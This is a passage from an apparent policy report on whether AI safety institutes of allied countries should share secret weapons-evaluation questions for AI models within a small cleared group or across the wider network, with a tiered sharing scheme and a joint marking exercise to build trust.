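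The agreement does not cover nuclear weapons. Australia and Canada would therefore still depend on American or British findings about whether a model could help design one. Britain and the United States also have closer arrangements of their own, including a ten-year agreement on countering weapons of mass destruction, according to CPE CBRND, the US military's office for CBRN defence equipment. This agreement covers research, testing and purchasing, so officials don't have to negotiate a new one for each project.

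### A small circle or an open network

A small group is less likely to leak a secret. To illustrate with an invented figure, if each member independently had a 2% chance each year of leaking a set of weapons questions, the chance of at least one leak would be about 8% a year with four members and 18% with ten. For nuclear or nerve-agent questions, even a small increase in that risk could outweigh the benefit of an extra opinion. Four countries that have shared defence research for decades also know how far to trust one another's laboratories.

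But such a circle would leave out most of the governments with models to test. Of the six middle powers considered here, only Canada belongs to the four-nation agreement, so the circle would exclude France's warhead designers and the chemists of South Korea and Switzerland. The four allies couldn't test an unreleased Korean model unless its developer agreed, and they wouldn't have to tell the Swiss or Emiratis what they found in Apertus or Falcon.

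A small group of institutes would miss problems that appear only in some languages, and a terrorist could ask a model for help in any language. In the third exercise, the agents and automatic markers behaved differently in Kiswahili, Telugu and Korean, and the institutes needed people who spoke those languages to find out why.

Belonging to the group wouldn't guarantee access to American models either. The June US order on Anthropic's models made no exception for allies, and Britain lost early access to new models in September. The four-nation agreement covers governments' own research, so it doesn't oblige companies to provide anything.

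IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a think-tank paper from before the network's first meeting, discussed dividing the network into tiers. All members could share software, statistical methods and harmless practice questions, while a cleared group wrote and kept the secret questions. The cleared group could also tell the other members which steps in making a weapon deserve the most attention, without explaining how to carry them out.

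The other members would need some reason to trust what the cleared group told them. The network could provide one through a joint exercise in which all ten members marked the same 50 answers on ordinary laboratory chemistry. If the cleared group's chemists agreed with experienced chemists from France, South Korea and Singapore on these unclassified questions, those countries would have better grounds for believing the group's verdicts on the secret ones.
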